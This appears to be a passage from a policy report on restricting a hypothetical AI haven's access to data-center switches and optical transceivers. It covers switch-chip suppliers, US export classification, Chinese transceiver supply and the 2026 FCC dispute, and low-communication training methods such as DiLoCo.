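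Celestica, a Canadian contract manufacturer, is the leading seller of Ethernet switches for the networks that join accelerators. Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* gives Dell'Oro's ranking for the second quarter of 2026 as Celestica, Nvidia, Arista and Cisco. Celestica and Arista build their switches mainly around Broadcom's chips, so a US order to Broadcom would affect both.

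Broadcom's share of the chips is less certain. The Machine Behind AI, an unsigned online book, estimates that Broadcom has 70% to 90% of cloud data center Ethernet switches, depending on the segment. The top of that range is too high for data centers in general, because Nvidia uses its own chips and takes more than a fifth of the revenue. The other main designers, Marvell and Cisco, are American, as are Broadcom and Nvidia. Marvell designs the Teralynx line, and Cisco's Silicon One G300 matched Tomahawk 6's capacity in February 2026.

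TSMC manufactures the leading switch chip designs. Broadcom's Tomahawk 4, which handles 25.6 terabits per second, uses TSMC's 7-nanometer process, according to TechPowerUp's *Broadcom Ships 25.6 Tbps Network Switch on 7 nm Chip*. Broadcom confirmed that every part of Tomahawk 6 is made at 3 nanometers, The Next Platform reports in *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs*.

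### How close Chinese suppliers are

Huawei is the main alternative. IDC puts its sales of all Ethernet switches at about $5.0 billion in the year to March 2026, when its quarterly share of the world market ranged from 5.8% to 10.6%. IDC does not report Huawei's data center sales separately, though The Next Platform thinks they must be sizable. Ruijie, another Chinese company, has also gained from spending on the ordinary networks that connect AI data centers to storage and users, according to Lightwave's *Arista, Cisco, Huawei, and Ruijie reap the benefits of AI front-end network* (2025).

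Sales of finished switches do not show who made the chips inside. MarketPublishers' *Global Data Center Ethernet Switch Chips Market Growth 2026-2032* lists Huawei and Centec, a Chinese chip designer, among the makers of data center switch chips, but being listed is not evidence that their chips are fast. The manufacturing process is a better guide to speed. SMIC already makes Huawei's logic chips at roughly the 7-nanometer level, so Chinese factories should be able to make a chip like Tomahawk 4, but probably not one like Tomahawk 6.

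Factory capacity would be a small obstacle to making the switch chips. Matching the example site's arithmetic speed would take about 500,000 Ascend 910Cs, which contain about a million logic dies. Even if the network needed 31,000 switches with one chip each, they would add only about 3% to the number of dies.

### The cost of older chips

The table shows what the example site would need with older chips if it kept the full 1.6 terabits per accelerator and used optical links throughout. It excludes the storage and management networks. Tomahawk 5, from 2022, handles 51.2 terabits per second. The extra cost is based on the earlier prices of $40,000 for a switch and $450 to $879 for an 800-gigabit transceiver, and is compared with the $12.5 billion site.

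| Chip | Ports used | Tiers | Switches | Transceivers (800-gigabit equivalent) | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk 6 | 512 of 200 gigabits, in 8 planes | 2 | 5,200 | 800,000 | None |
| Tomahawk 5 | 512 of 100 gigabits, in 16 planes | 2 | 10,400 | 800,000 | About 2% |
| Tomahawk 5 | 256 of 200 gigabits, in 8 planes | 3 | 15,600 | 1.2 million | 5–6% |
| Tomahawk 4 | 256 of 100 gigabits, in 16 planes | 3 | 31,300 | 1.2 million | 10–11% |

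A haven limited to chips one generation old could avoid the third tier by splitting each accelerator's connection into sixteen links instead of eight. It would then need twice as many switches but no additional transceivers. The network adapters would have to spread traffic over all sixteen planes, and the builder would have to lay twice as many separate links.

At this scale, a network built with chips two generations old needs the third tier and six times as many switches. At 20 switches to a rack, they would fill about 1,560 racks, more than the accelerators do. Tomahawk 4's ports run at no more than 400 gigabits per second, so the site would need 2.4 million slower transceivers. The prices assumed for old switches are probably too high, but the table leaves out the extra cabling, floor space and electricity.

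All About Circuits reports in its article on Broadcom's launch that three tiers of slower switches need 67% more optical modules than two tiers of Tomahawk 6 and use about twice the power. The 67% matches the ratio of five switch ports to three. Including the modules at the accelerator end makes the increase 50% (six against four), as in the table. Doubling the example site's network power would add about 29 megawatts, or 8% of the computing load. Broadcom had an interest in making the older equipment look bad, but a rich haven could afford the extra modules and power even at these figures.

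Older chips slow the work in ways the table does not show. On the longest routes, packets pass through five switches instead of three, which adds delay. A larger network also has more parts that can fail during a training run.

### Export classification

Most network switches are among the least restricted items on the US export control list. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the US government's online version of the rules, as of August 2026 places packet switches, routers and their components in ECCN 5A991.c. That entry is subject only to anti-terrorism controls, which concern a few states such as Iran and North Korea. The entry starts at port speeds of 33 megabits per second. A 200-gigabit port is about 6,000 times faster, but the entry covers AI cluster switches and office switches alike.

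A stricter entry, 4A003.g, covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes per second. A 200-gigabit link carries 25 gigabytes per second, so every modern AI switch exceeds that threshold. Whether the entry covers a switch therefore depends on whether its maker designed it for that purpose. An InfiniBand switch fits that description better than an Ethernet switch that a bank might also buy. BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, once raised the threshold from 80 megabytes to 1.25 gigabytes per second as ordinary equipment got faster.

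Exporters could send even a switch in 4A003.g to most havens without an individual license. BIS controls the entry for national security reasons but allows License Exception GBS ("Shipments to Country Group B countries"; OCR, 2020). Country Group B includes most of the world but not China.

Encryption can put a switch in a different part of the list. Cisco's *Global Trade Compliance* says that its products generally fall in Categories 4 and 5, which include information security equipment. An exception covers most exports of commercial encryption products, so this classification adds paperwork more often than it stops a sale.

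No entry on the list controls switches for AI use. Switches exported inside a complete rack are classified with it as an advanced computer, so the accelerator controls cover them. BIS's end-use controls on supercomputers, described in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), might also cover a switch that the seller knew was going into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS aimed these controls at China and other arms-embargoed countries, so they would not cover a haven elsewhere.

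Withdrawing the GBS exception for the haven would be the quickest change, but it would affect only switches in 4A003.g. To control ordinary Ethernet switches, BIS would need a new entry, perhaps with a limit on total capacity like the bandwidth-density limit for HBM. Other governments could adapt existing law in the same way. For example, the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department publishes a control list with an almost identical 4A003(g).

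### Switches as a lever

The number of suppliers favors the coalition. Refusing would also cost the makers little if, as Boujelbene expects, supply limits the market for at least another one to two years.

Whether China joins the coalition matters more than the American companies' market share. At $40,000 each, 6,000 switches would cost $240 million, about 5% of Huawei's yearly Ethernet switch sales. The 31,300 switches in the Tomahawk 4 design would equal about 25% of those sales, a large order but not an impossible one over two or three years. If Huawei were willing to sell, a haven with no stock would go without switches for no longer than Huawei took to deliver them. If China joined the coalition, a haven would have to rely on stocks, second-hand equipment and diversion.

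Old equipment would be the easiest to divert. The newest switches go mostly to companies building AI clusters, and a maker could ask each of them to account for its units. Tomahawk 4 switches have been in ordinary cloud data centers for years, and as owners replace them, some will reach the second-hand market. A haven could also order through its telephone company, a bank and a university, all of which have plausible reasons to buy switches. Splitting the purchase into sixty orders of 100 might avoid the attention that a single order for 6,000 identical machines would attract. The whole purchase would be about 0.6% of annual worldwide spending on data center Ethernet switches at the early 2026 rate.

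A control strict enough to seriously hinder the haven would also affect ordinary customers. If the coalition set its limit just below 51.2 terabits per second, the haven could build the Tomahawk 4 network, raising the planned cost of the site by about a tenth. If the limit were just below 25.6 terabits per second, the haven could still use 12.8-terabit chips, three generations behind Tomahawk 6. It would need about 62,500 switches, which would raise the cost by roughly a fifth. That lower limit would also cover equipment that telecom companies, banks and hospitals use, so officials would have to review many harmless sales.

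These limits would barely affect a small haven. An eight-plane network for 1,152 accelerators needs 216 Tomahawk 4 switches, which would cost less than $9 million even if bought new. Switch controls are therefore a useful addition to accelerator controls against a large site, mainly if China cooperates, but a poor substitute for them against a small one.

### Software, updates and support

A coalition could also cut off support for switches that the haven already had. A switch runs an operating system that sets its routes, monitors its links and controls the chip. The switch's maker usually supplies this software, along with updates, technical advice and replacement parts. An operator whose support contract ended would usually lose only bug fixes and help at first. Makers can also sell features that need a license key, and US rules can require an export license to send the key (see the section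 on the law).

How much a haven depended on its supplier would vary with what it bought. Nvidia sells its Spectrum-X switches in a package with its own network adapters and cables, and the system works best when the software on all of them matches. An operator that lost access to Nvidia's updates might have trouble adding newer accelerators to such a network.

A haven that expected a cutoff could buy "white-box" switches, which contract manufacturers sell without their own operating system. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ethernet gains on InfiniBand in data center connectivity market* (2026), the largest cloud companies already favor these manufacturers. The haven can install SONiC, an open-source operating system that Microsoft first developed. Nobody can withdraw the copies it already has, and its own engineers can maintain the software.

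Open software leaves some of this dependence in place. SONiC controls the switch chip through a library that the chip's designer normally supplies without source code. If Broadcom withdrew support, a haven could keep using its copy for years, but it would get no fixes and no library for newer chips. New types of transceivers can also need software changes. Losing support would therefore interfere more with expansion than with running the existing network.

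Spares can cover hardware failures only for a time. At the invented 2% annual failure rate used earlier for transceivers, the 5,176 main switches would need about 104 replacements a year. A stock of 260 spares, or 5%, would last two and a half years and cost about $10 million. After that, each failed lower switch would cut the bandwidth of up to 256 accelerators by an eighth. The operator could move work away from those accelerators or take a switch from a less busy part of the site.

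## Optical transceivers and China's share of their supply

The 100,000-accelerator site needs 800,000 optical transceivers of 800 gigabits each, or 400,000 if the first tier uses copper cables. Chinese companies sell about two-thirds of the world's supply. They buy most of their fastest lasers and signal processors from American and Japanese companies. The laser makers need indium, a metal that comes mostly from China.

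### Inside the module

A transceiver sends data over several lanes, which are separate streams of light. An 800-gigabit transceiver usually has eight lanes of 100 gigabits per second or four of 200. The light in each lane switches among four levels of brightness. Each level stands for two bits, so a 100-gigabit lane changes level about 50 billion times a second.

The light comes from a laser. Silicon tends to release energy as heat instead of light, as Quinn explains in the newsletter ChinaTalk, so laser makers use indium phosphide, which they can tune to a wavelength that suits the fiber. A modulator then turns the steady beam into the pattern of levels. In an electro-absorption modulated laser (EML), the modulator sits on the same chip as the laser and absorbs more or less light as its voltage changes. A module that uses EMLs needs one per lane. The other common design, silicon photonics,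 puts the modulators on a silicon chip and lights them with continuous-wave (CW) lasers, which shine steadily. One CW laser can serve several lanes, so the module needs fewer lasers.

The electrical signal loses much of its shape on its way from the switch chip to the module in the front panel. A digital signal processor (DSP) cleans it up, using about half the module's power. A microcontroller sets the laser, controls the DSP and communicates with the switch. For incoming data, a photodetector turns the light into a weak current, which an amplifier boosts so the DSP can read it. Lenses and filters guide the light between these parts, and an isolator shields the laser from reflections.

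The module maker must then fit all this into one small case and line up the lasers, lenses and fiber. The core of the fiber used for longer runs is less than a hundredth of a millimeter wide, so a slight misalignment loses much of the light. Each module also needs testing, and large customers test a new supplier's product before they buy it in volume. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) compares Innolight, the largest Chinese module maker, to Foxconn, which assembles phones for other brands. Cignal AI, a research firm that tracks optical equipment, thinks assembly and testing would be harder to expand than laser production.

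### From the laser back to the metal

A laser starts as a wafer of indium phosphide. A crystal grower combines indium and phosphorus under high pressure and slices the crystal into wafers. The laser maker or a specialist supplier then grows very thin layers of related materials on the wafer. This step, called epitaxy, sets the laser's wavelength. Japan's Sumitomo Electric and the American company AXT are among the largest wafer makers, but AXT makes its wafers in China.

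Indium is a by-product of zinc refining, so higher prices do not quickly increase its supply by much. China refines about 70% of the world's indium, and South Korea, Japan and Canada refine most of the rest.

| Layer | Leading suppliers | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers | Lumentum and Coherent (United States), Mitsubishi Electric (Japan) | A coalition without China, for the fastest types |
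| Modulators | The laser makers for EMLs, various chip designers for silicon photonics | Partly a coalition without China |
| DSPs | Broadcom and Marvell | The United States |
| Microcontrollers | Many ordinary chipmakers | Nobody, in practice |
| Photodetectors and amplifiers | The laser makers, and American chip companies such as Macom and Semtech | Largely a coalition without China |
| Lenses, filters and isolators | Mostly Chinese companies | China |
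| Assembly and testing | Innolight and Eoptolink | China |
| Indium phosphide wafers | Sumitomo Electric, AXT | Japan for some, China for some |
| Indium | Chinese refiners | China |

Chinese companies are moving into lasers. *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026), by the market tracker TrendForce, estimates that Chinese makers had 16% of the world's capacity for EMLs and CW lasers in 2025 and will have 28% by 2028. In late 2026 one of them, Yuanjie, announced its fourth expansion of the year, a laser line that it expects to build in a leased factory in 12 months. *美限制陸光通訊產業陰影下 陸光晶片巨頭年內四度擴產* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, says that one customer had just ordered 1.74 billion yuan of lasers from the company, more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year.

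The DSP is harder to replace. According to a machine-generated summary of an article from Caixin Global, a Chinese business news site, Beijing wants Chinese suppliers to meet 45% of domestic demand for high-end 200-gigabit EMLs by 2028, but Chinese companies lag far behind in advanced DSPs.

### What the published shares count

Published shares for Chinese companies range from 27% to about two-thirds, mostly because they measure different things.

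| Share | Companies | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 56% (TrendForce) | All Chinese module makers | Contract manufacturing capacity, 2026 |
| 46% (TrendForce) | Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group | The same capacity |
| About two-thirds (Counterpoint Research) | All Chinese module makers | Modules supplied |
| About 60% (Counterpoint Research) | All Chinese module makers | Module revenue |
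| Over 60% (Caixin Global) | Innolight and Eoptolink | Modules of 800 gigabits and faster |
| 34% (Cignal AI) | Innolight | Data center optical component revenue, first quarter of 2026 |
| 27% (Counterpoint Research) | Innolight | Module revenue, 2025 |

Counterpoint's unit and revenue figures imply that Chinese modules are cheaper on average. If Chinese makers sell two-thirds of the units and earn 60% of the revenue, their average price is 0.9 times the world average (0.60 ÷ 0.667), while other makers' is 1.2 times (0.40 ÷ 0.333). Chinese companies lead in the fastest modules, which are expensive, but they also sell many slower ones at home. US chip controls have kept Chinese cloud companies to smaller clusters with 100- and 400-gigabit links.

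The two figures for Innolight's share cover different periods. Cignal AI says the share rose from 25% to 34% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, so 27% for 2025 is plausible.

TrendForce's 56% is a share of manufacturing capacity. It may be lower than Counterpoint's two-thirds because makers that keep their lines busier than their competitors have a larger share of sales than of capacity. The two firms may also define the market differently.

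Caixin's figure is the most relevant to the example site, which uses 800-gigabit modules. It covers only two companies, so the share of all Chinese makers must be higher. Caixin also puts total shipments at more than 63 million modules a year by the end of 2026, over 60% of them at 800 gigabits or faster. The site's 800,000 modules would be about 2% of a year's shipments at those speeds.

All these shares include what Chinese companies make abroad. Innolight and Eoptolink have high-volume lines in Thailand, so the share made inside China is smaller. Beijing could probably still stop sales from Thailand by giving orders to the parent companies, but the goods would not pass through Chinese customs.

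### The US dispute of 2026

In October 2025 the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Stephen Feinberg, recommended adding eight companies, including Innolight and Eoptolink, to a list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) describes this list as a usual first step toward barring government purchases. The Pentagon added Innolight in 2026. According to Quinn, the resulting restrictions bind only the Pentagon, so cloud companies could keep buying from Innolight.

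The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, has more power over commercial sales. Most electronic devices need its authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that the FCC cannot authorize equipment on its Covered List, which contains products that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Models authorized before a listing stay legal, but any new model or variant needs its own authorization.

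The FCC's Covered List originally named specific companies, such as Huawei. Since December 2025 the FCC has also added whole categories of foreign-made products, an expansion described in *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026). A maker can apply for conditional approval if it commits to moving production to the United States.

On July 22, 2026, the FCC voted to bar devices that contain important parts from companies on its Covered List (CNA, *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms*, 2026). The order gives optical transceivers as an example of such parts (Fierce Network, *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be ‘terrible,’ analysts say*). But the rule applies only to parts from listed companies, and Quinn points out that the largest Chinese transceiver makers are not listed. Lee and Cheng's *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (2026) reached the same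 conclusion in September. The rule took effect on October 13. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) says the FCC first used it in early November, against two products with chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon.

On August 4, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. According to the story, which FBC News carried as *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026), officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service, and hoped to publish the ban in 2026.

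Technical analysts doubted most of that rationale. Quinn argues only disruption is plausible, because cloud companies encrypt data before it reaches the module and the module has no way to send data elsewhere. Researchers have shown that someone could hide a malicious circuit in a chip, but nobody has publicly documented one in a transceiver. Cignal AI sees no genuine security risk, but Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert quoted by Reuters, thinks transceivers definitely pose a risk.

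Cloud companies objected mainly because of supply. *EXCLUSIVE-Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a meeting between Microsoft, other companies and White House officials. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, wrote to the FCC on August 13 to oppose a listing. Its general counsel, John Miller, said that AI chips already bought could sit unused for lack of transceivers. But the House of Representatives' committee on China backed the ban, and in September members of both parties introduced a bill to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive government systems.

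Officials also considered a rule covering only modules of 3.2 terabits per second and above. Morgan Stanley expects makers to increase production of these in 2028 and customers to install them widely in 2029, so it would give American suppliers time to expand. A ban on every new model would have an earlier effect because, as Cignal AI notes, cheaper or revised versions of 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules would count as new.

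On November 18, AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026), another Reuters report, said that the administration planned to go ahead with the ban but could still shelve it. A week later, Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) listed drones, routers, power inverters and robots as the categories of foreign-made products on the Covered List, but not transceivers. UDN reported around the end of the month that the government had still not formally announced a listing, so the ban was still a draft going into December 2026.

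### Why an import ban would not hurt a haven

If the FCC adopts the ban, it would restrict what American buyers can import but would not stop Innolight from selling to a haven. It might help the haven by freeing Chinese production capacity.

Cignal AI estimates that Innolight earned $2.6 billion from data center optics in the first quarter of 2026 and that US cloud companies provide more than 60% of its business. At that rate, Innolight's sales to them exceed $6 billion a year. At the earlier prices of $450 to $879 per module, the haven's 800,000 modules would cost $360 million to $700 million, roughly 6% to 11% of those US sales. If Innolight were losing American customers, it would welcome the order. TrendForce also expects tighter US policy to leave new Chinese suppliers with excess capacity at home.

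The dispute is still useful evidence of how much an export denial would hurt the United States, because it shows how dependent the country is on Chinese modules. Beijing could withhold them if a coalition without China took steps that Beijing opposed.

### A coalition without China

If the United States, Japan and their partners refused to sell finished modules to the haven, it could buy Chinese ones. These governments would have to pressure the Chinese makers by withholding DSPs and lasers from any company that supplied the haven. The foreign direct product rule already works in a similar way for Korean memory, and DSPs from Broadcom and Marvell are themselves American products.

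Innolight would have good reason to comply, because it would otherwise risk losing the parts for a business worth some $10 billion a year to win an order worth at most $700 million. Overseas customers accounted for more than 90% of Innolight's and Eoptolink's sales in 2025, according to Caixin.

A smaller Chinese company with few foreign customers would have less to lose by defying the foreign restriction. It could build the modules from stockpiled DSPs, and Beijing could forbid Chinese companies from obeying the restriction. Broadcom and Marvell would also have trouble tracing the diverted DSPs, because the haven would need only 800,000 in a market that ships tens of millions of modules a year. They would need sales records from Chinese companies that might not want to share them.

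The haven could also connect more of its racks with slower modules, if Chinese suppliers could make enough DSPs for those speeds. Or it could use modules with no DSP, which some makers sell. These rely on the switch chip to correct the signal, but they need suitable switches and work over shorter distances. The laser restriction will also have less effect as Chinese laser production grows.

This lever would therefore work best against a large site that needed the fastest modules soon, while China's leading makers still valued American parts and customers more than sales to one haven. It would weaken if US import bans cut the makers off from those customers.

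### A coalition that includes China

If China joined, the coalition would hold nearly all of the supply of optical transceivers. The Foundation for American Innovation says that eight of the ten largest suppliers are Chinese. The coalition would already cover Coherent and Lumentum, the main American makers. Thailand would also matter because of its Chinese-owned factories.

The rule would have to apply to companies wherever they manufacture. Cignal AI notes that Innolight sells outside China as TeraHop, and asks how a rule would treat a module with an American DSP and American optics that TeraHop assembled in Malaysia, or one that Cisco sold under its own label. A coalition that controlled only exports from Chinese ports would miss these sales.

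A haven could not easily build a substitute, since it would need lasers and DSPs as well as an assembly line, and coalition members would control those too. It would have to stockpile or divert modules. At about 30 cubic centimeters each, 800,000 modules take up about 24 cubic meters without packaging, so they would fill a few containers. Telecom companies, energy companies and ordinary cloud providers all buy the same goods. Even at three times the normal price, diverted modules would cost at most $2.1 billion, about 17% of the estimated cost of the site. Finding 2% of a year's fast modules would be harder, since leading laser makers have orders into 2028, according to UDN.

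A transceiver shortage would have little effect on a small haven. The 1,152 accelerators in Supermicro's 5-megawatt unit would need about 9,200 transceivers, costing $4 million to $8 million, and copper cables could replace many of them because the racks are close together.

### How long it would take to replace Chinese assembly

A coalition without China would need its own source of modules if Beijing retaliated. Estimates of how long it would take to replace Chinese supply range from more than a year to a decade. Counterpoint Research says that Coherent and Lumentum could not absorb Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months. Cignal AI thinks that Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer, would need years to replace the main Chinese suppliers. Analysts cited by Caixin expect other makers to meet only 20% to 30% of demand if the United States cuts off Chinese supply. The cloud companies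 told US officials that they might need up to ten years, though they had an interest in giving a long estimate.

Much of the spread could come from assumptions about growth. If non-Chinese makers supply a third of all modules, they must triple their output to replace the rest. If they increased output by 50% a year and demand stood still, this would take 2.7 years. If demand also grew by 30% a year, it would take about 7.7 years, because most of the new output would go to new demand.

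Current alternatives to Chinese suppliers are small. Applied Optoelectronics, an American maker, had record company-wide revenue of $269.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (IBTimes AU, *Applied Optoelectronics Stock Tumbles 11% As AI Optics Sell-Off Resumes*, 2026). That was about a tenth of what Innolight earned from data center optics alone two quarters earlier. Coherent has some of its factories in China. Taiwan could help, but Coherent and Lumentum make their own CW lasers, so orders that move to them would benefit Taiwanese laser suppliers less than it might seem. These suppliers could gain orders and still face disruption at first (Han, *US curbs on Chinese optical modules cloud Taiwan suppliers*, 2026).

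These estimates matter mostly for the coalition's own exposure, since a haven needs far fewer modules than the United States. If China alone refused to sell, a haven could try to buy from Coherent and other non-Chinese makers, which produce a third of world output, or about 21 million modules a year. The 800,000 modules it needs would be about 4% of that.

### Indium phosphide as counter-pressure

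China has required export licenses for indium phosphide since February 2025. A license system lets officials slow or refuse particular shipments without announcing a ban. AsiaOne reports that US companies warned the White House that China might respond to a transceiver ban by stopping exports altogether, which would hurt American companies that make their own optics. TrendForce sees the same risk for wafers with the laser layers already grown on them.

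Cignal AI adds that China's controls on rare earths could also cut off the supply of optical isolators, which need rare earths. It compares the situation to mutually assured destruction and thinks the United States has little leverage if China withholds key components.

That seems too pessimistic, because a ban would hurt China's own exporters. Most high-end lasers come from outside China, and Innolight and Eoptolink buy them from the companies that a ban would cut off from wafers. Chinese laser makers, with 16% of capacity in 2025, could not replace the lost supply. Beijing could reduce the damage by licensing wafers only for lasers that go into Chinese modules, but it would have to trust foreign laser makers' records or station someone in their factories.

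The threat will grow as the Chinese share of laser capacity rises. A coalition could prepare by stockpiling wafers, which are small and keep well, and by paying Japanese makers to expand. Indium refined in South Korea, Japan and Canada could meet some of the demand, though screen makers, who use indium in a transparent coating, would compete for it.

A Chinese wafer ban would not directly affect a haven, because it would buy finished modules. It might still suffer through higher prices.

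### Optics inside the switch

New designs move the optical parts closer to the switch chip. In near-packaged optics, the part that converts the signal sits on the circuit board a few centimeters from the chip. In co-packaged optics, it sits on the same base as the chip, and a separate plug-in unit holds the lasers. The electrical signal then travels a much shorter distance, so the design can omit the DSP that a plug-in module needs. Broadcom and Nvidia have developed co-packaged switches with TSMC.

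Co-packaged switches would cut the example site's need for separate modules by three-quarters, from 800,000 to 200,000, if its accelerators kept ordinary modules. Three of every four modules in its two-tier network plug into switches, and co-packaged switches have those optics built in. A coalition that refused to supply the switches would also withhold the optics inside them.

This would help a coalition without China, whose members already control the fastest switch chips. Caixin describes the technology as a long-term threat to Chinese module makers, who are investing in it as a precaution. They could keep part of the business, since Cignal AI expects Chinese assembly lines to supply some of the plug-in laser units. TrendForce warns that the FCC's ban might extend to these optical parts and switches that contain them.

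The haven could decline the new design and build the network described earlier, as long as Chinese companies sell plug-in modules and older switches with ordinary ports remain available. If cloud companies move to co-packaged optics, module makers may also have spare capacity and more reason to sell to a haven.

Maintenance would change more. A technician can replace a failed plug-in module in a minute, but Quinn notes that servicing co-packaged optics is much more expensive. A failure in the optics beside the chip could mean repairing or replacing the whole switch. A haven with such switches would depend more on the maker's repair service, which a coalition could cut off.

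### Modules for long distances

Links between sites tens or hundreds of kilometers apart use a different kind of module, the coherent transceiver (unrelated to the company Coherent). It encodes data in the phase of the light as well as its strength, and needs a more powerful DSP to read it. Cignal AI reports that Marvell, Ciena and Cisco's subsidiary Acacia dominate the 400-gigabit generation, with Nokia joining them at 800 gigabits, and that all four make their modules outside China. A coalition without China could therefore withhold these modules much more effectively than those used inside a data center. Huawei makes its own long-distance equipment, though, so the haven would still have one possible supplier. The restriction would matter most to a haven that spread its accelerators over several sites and needed fast links between them.

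## Training with little communication between sites

Denying a haven switches and transceivers would hinder training far more than inference. But since 2023, researchers have published methods that let groups of accelerators train separately and exchange results only occasionally. One team has trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way over internet connections. Each group still needs fast internal links, so these methods could replace only part of a haven's network.

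### Why ordinary training needs a fast network

In ordinary training, each group of accelerators holds a copy of the model. At each step, the groups process different text, and each calculates a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the adjustment each parameter needs. The groups then average their gradients and make the same adjustments, so their copies stay identical. Every group must wait for the slowest to finish before starting the next step.

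The gradient has one value for every parameter, so training a model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per value, means sending 200 gigabytes at every step. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second, this takes 160 seconds. If the calculation takes 5 seconds, the accelerators spend 97% of their time waiting. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, in this way over home connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years.

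### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed the method on which most later work builds. They work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the name is short for Distributed Low-Communication. A round of training goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ, and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps, using an ordinary optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into adjustments). Site m ends with parameters θₘ.
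3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The M sites average these changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer uses Δ to update the shared parameters, and every site receives the result.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and one site moves it to 0.90 while another moves it to 0.94. Simple averaging would set it to 0.92, a drop of 0.08. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, called momentum, so a parameter that has been falling for several rounds would end up lower than 0.92. Douillard and colleagues found that using momentum worked much better than simple averaging.

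The main test of DiLoCo used a model of 150 million parameters and eight workers that exchanged updates every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means better text prediction), compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same computation and running time. Ordinary training reached 14.72 when it split the same computation into eight times as many smaller steps, but this took eight times as long. Exchanging updates less often did little harm up to a point, with perplexity only 2.9% higher when workers exchanged them every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50.

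### Later versions

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic, but each exchange still sends a whole copy of the model at once while the accelerators wait. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into fragments, sends them one at a time while training continues, and reduces each value sent to 4 bits.

SparseLoCo goes further by sending only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that sends 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That averages 14 bits for every 64 parameters instead of 32 bits for each parameter, a 146-fold reduction (64 × 32 ÷ 14). Each site records what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so small changes that persist are eventually sent.

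Google's latest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), lets each group of accelerators train at its own speed instead of waiting for the others. Each group sends fragments to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program combines whatever has arrived after a short wait and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. If a group fails, the others keep training and it rejoins later. In one test, half the groups used an older generation of Google's chips and the slowest ran 18% behind the fastest, but the model was about as good as when every group waited for the rest.

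Training in separate groups that communicate little could help a haven that has mixed equipment and no spare parts. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, training split across eight such groups spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that drops failed chips and continues.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* and *SPICE* (2026) remove the central program. Each site swaps changes with some of the others, so the copies of the model stay close but not identical. In the *SPICE* experiments, when communication was tightly limited, sending fewer values to more sites produced better models than sending more values to fewer sites.

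### The bandwidth worked through

If the sites training the 100-billion-parameter model use 1 byte per value and exchange data every 100 steps, they send 100 gigabytes every 500 seconds. This takes 80 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. Accelerators that stopped to wait would lose 14% of their time (80 ÷ 580). If they kept training while the data moved, a link of 1.6 gigabits per second would be enough.

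Sparse exchange reduces the upload to 2.7 gigabytes. The download shrinks less, because each site picks different values to send and every other site must download all of them. With 20 sites, each downloads about 52 gigabytes per round, which takes 42 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. The download grows in proportion to the number of sites.

Ordinary commercial connections can reach these speeds. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. A haven with several sites could therefore do without the fast long-distance modules that a coalition might withhold.

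### The largest runs over the internet

In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, at up to 14 sites with eight H100s each. The sites exchanged 1-byte values every 100 steps. According to Lidin and colleagues, each round took 38 minutes of training and 8.3 minutes of communication. Another company, Nous Research, trained the 40-billion-parameter model Consilience with a method that exchanges compressed updates at every step.

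Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March 2026, is much larger. Up to 20 sites took part, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators. Anyone with the equipment could join in return for payment, and a program scored each site's contribution before accepting it. The sites trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results.

The reported link speeds are inconsistent with that time. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At the compression they describe, each site would upload 2 gigabytes per round and download about 37, and the download alone would take about ten minutes. Perhaps the limit applied to each accelerator instead of each site. If so, a site with eight accelerators would finish the download in about 75 seconds, but it would need a connection of about 4 gigabits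 per second.

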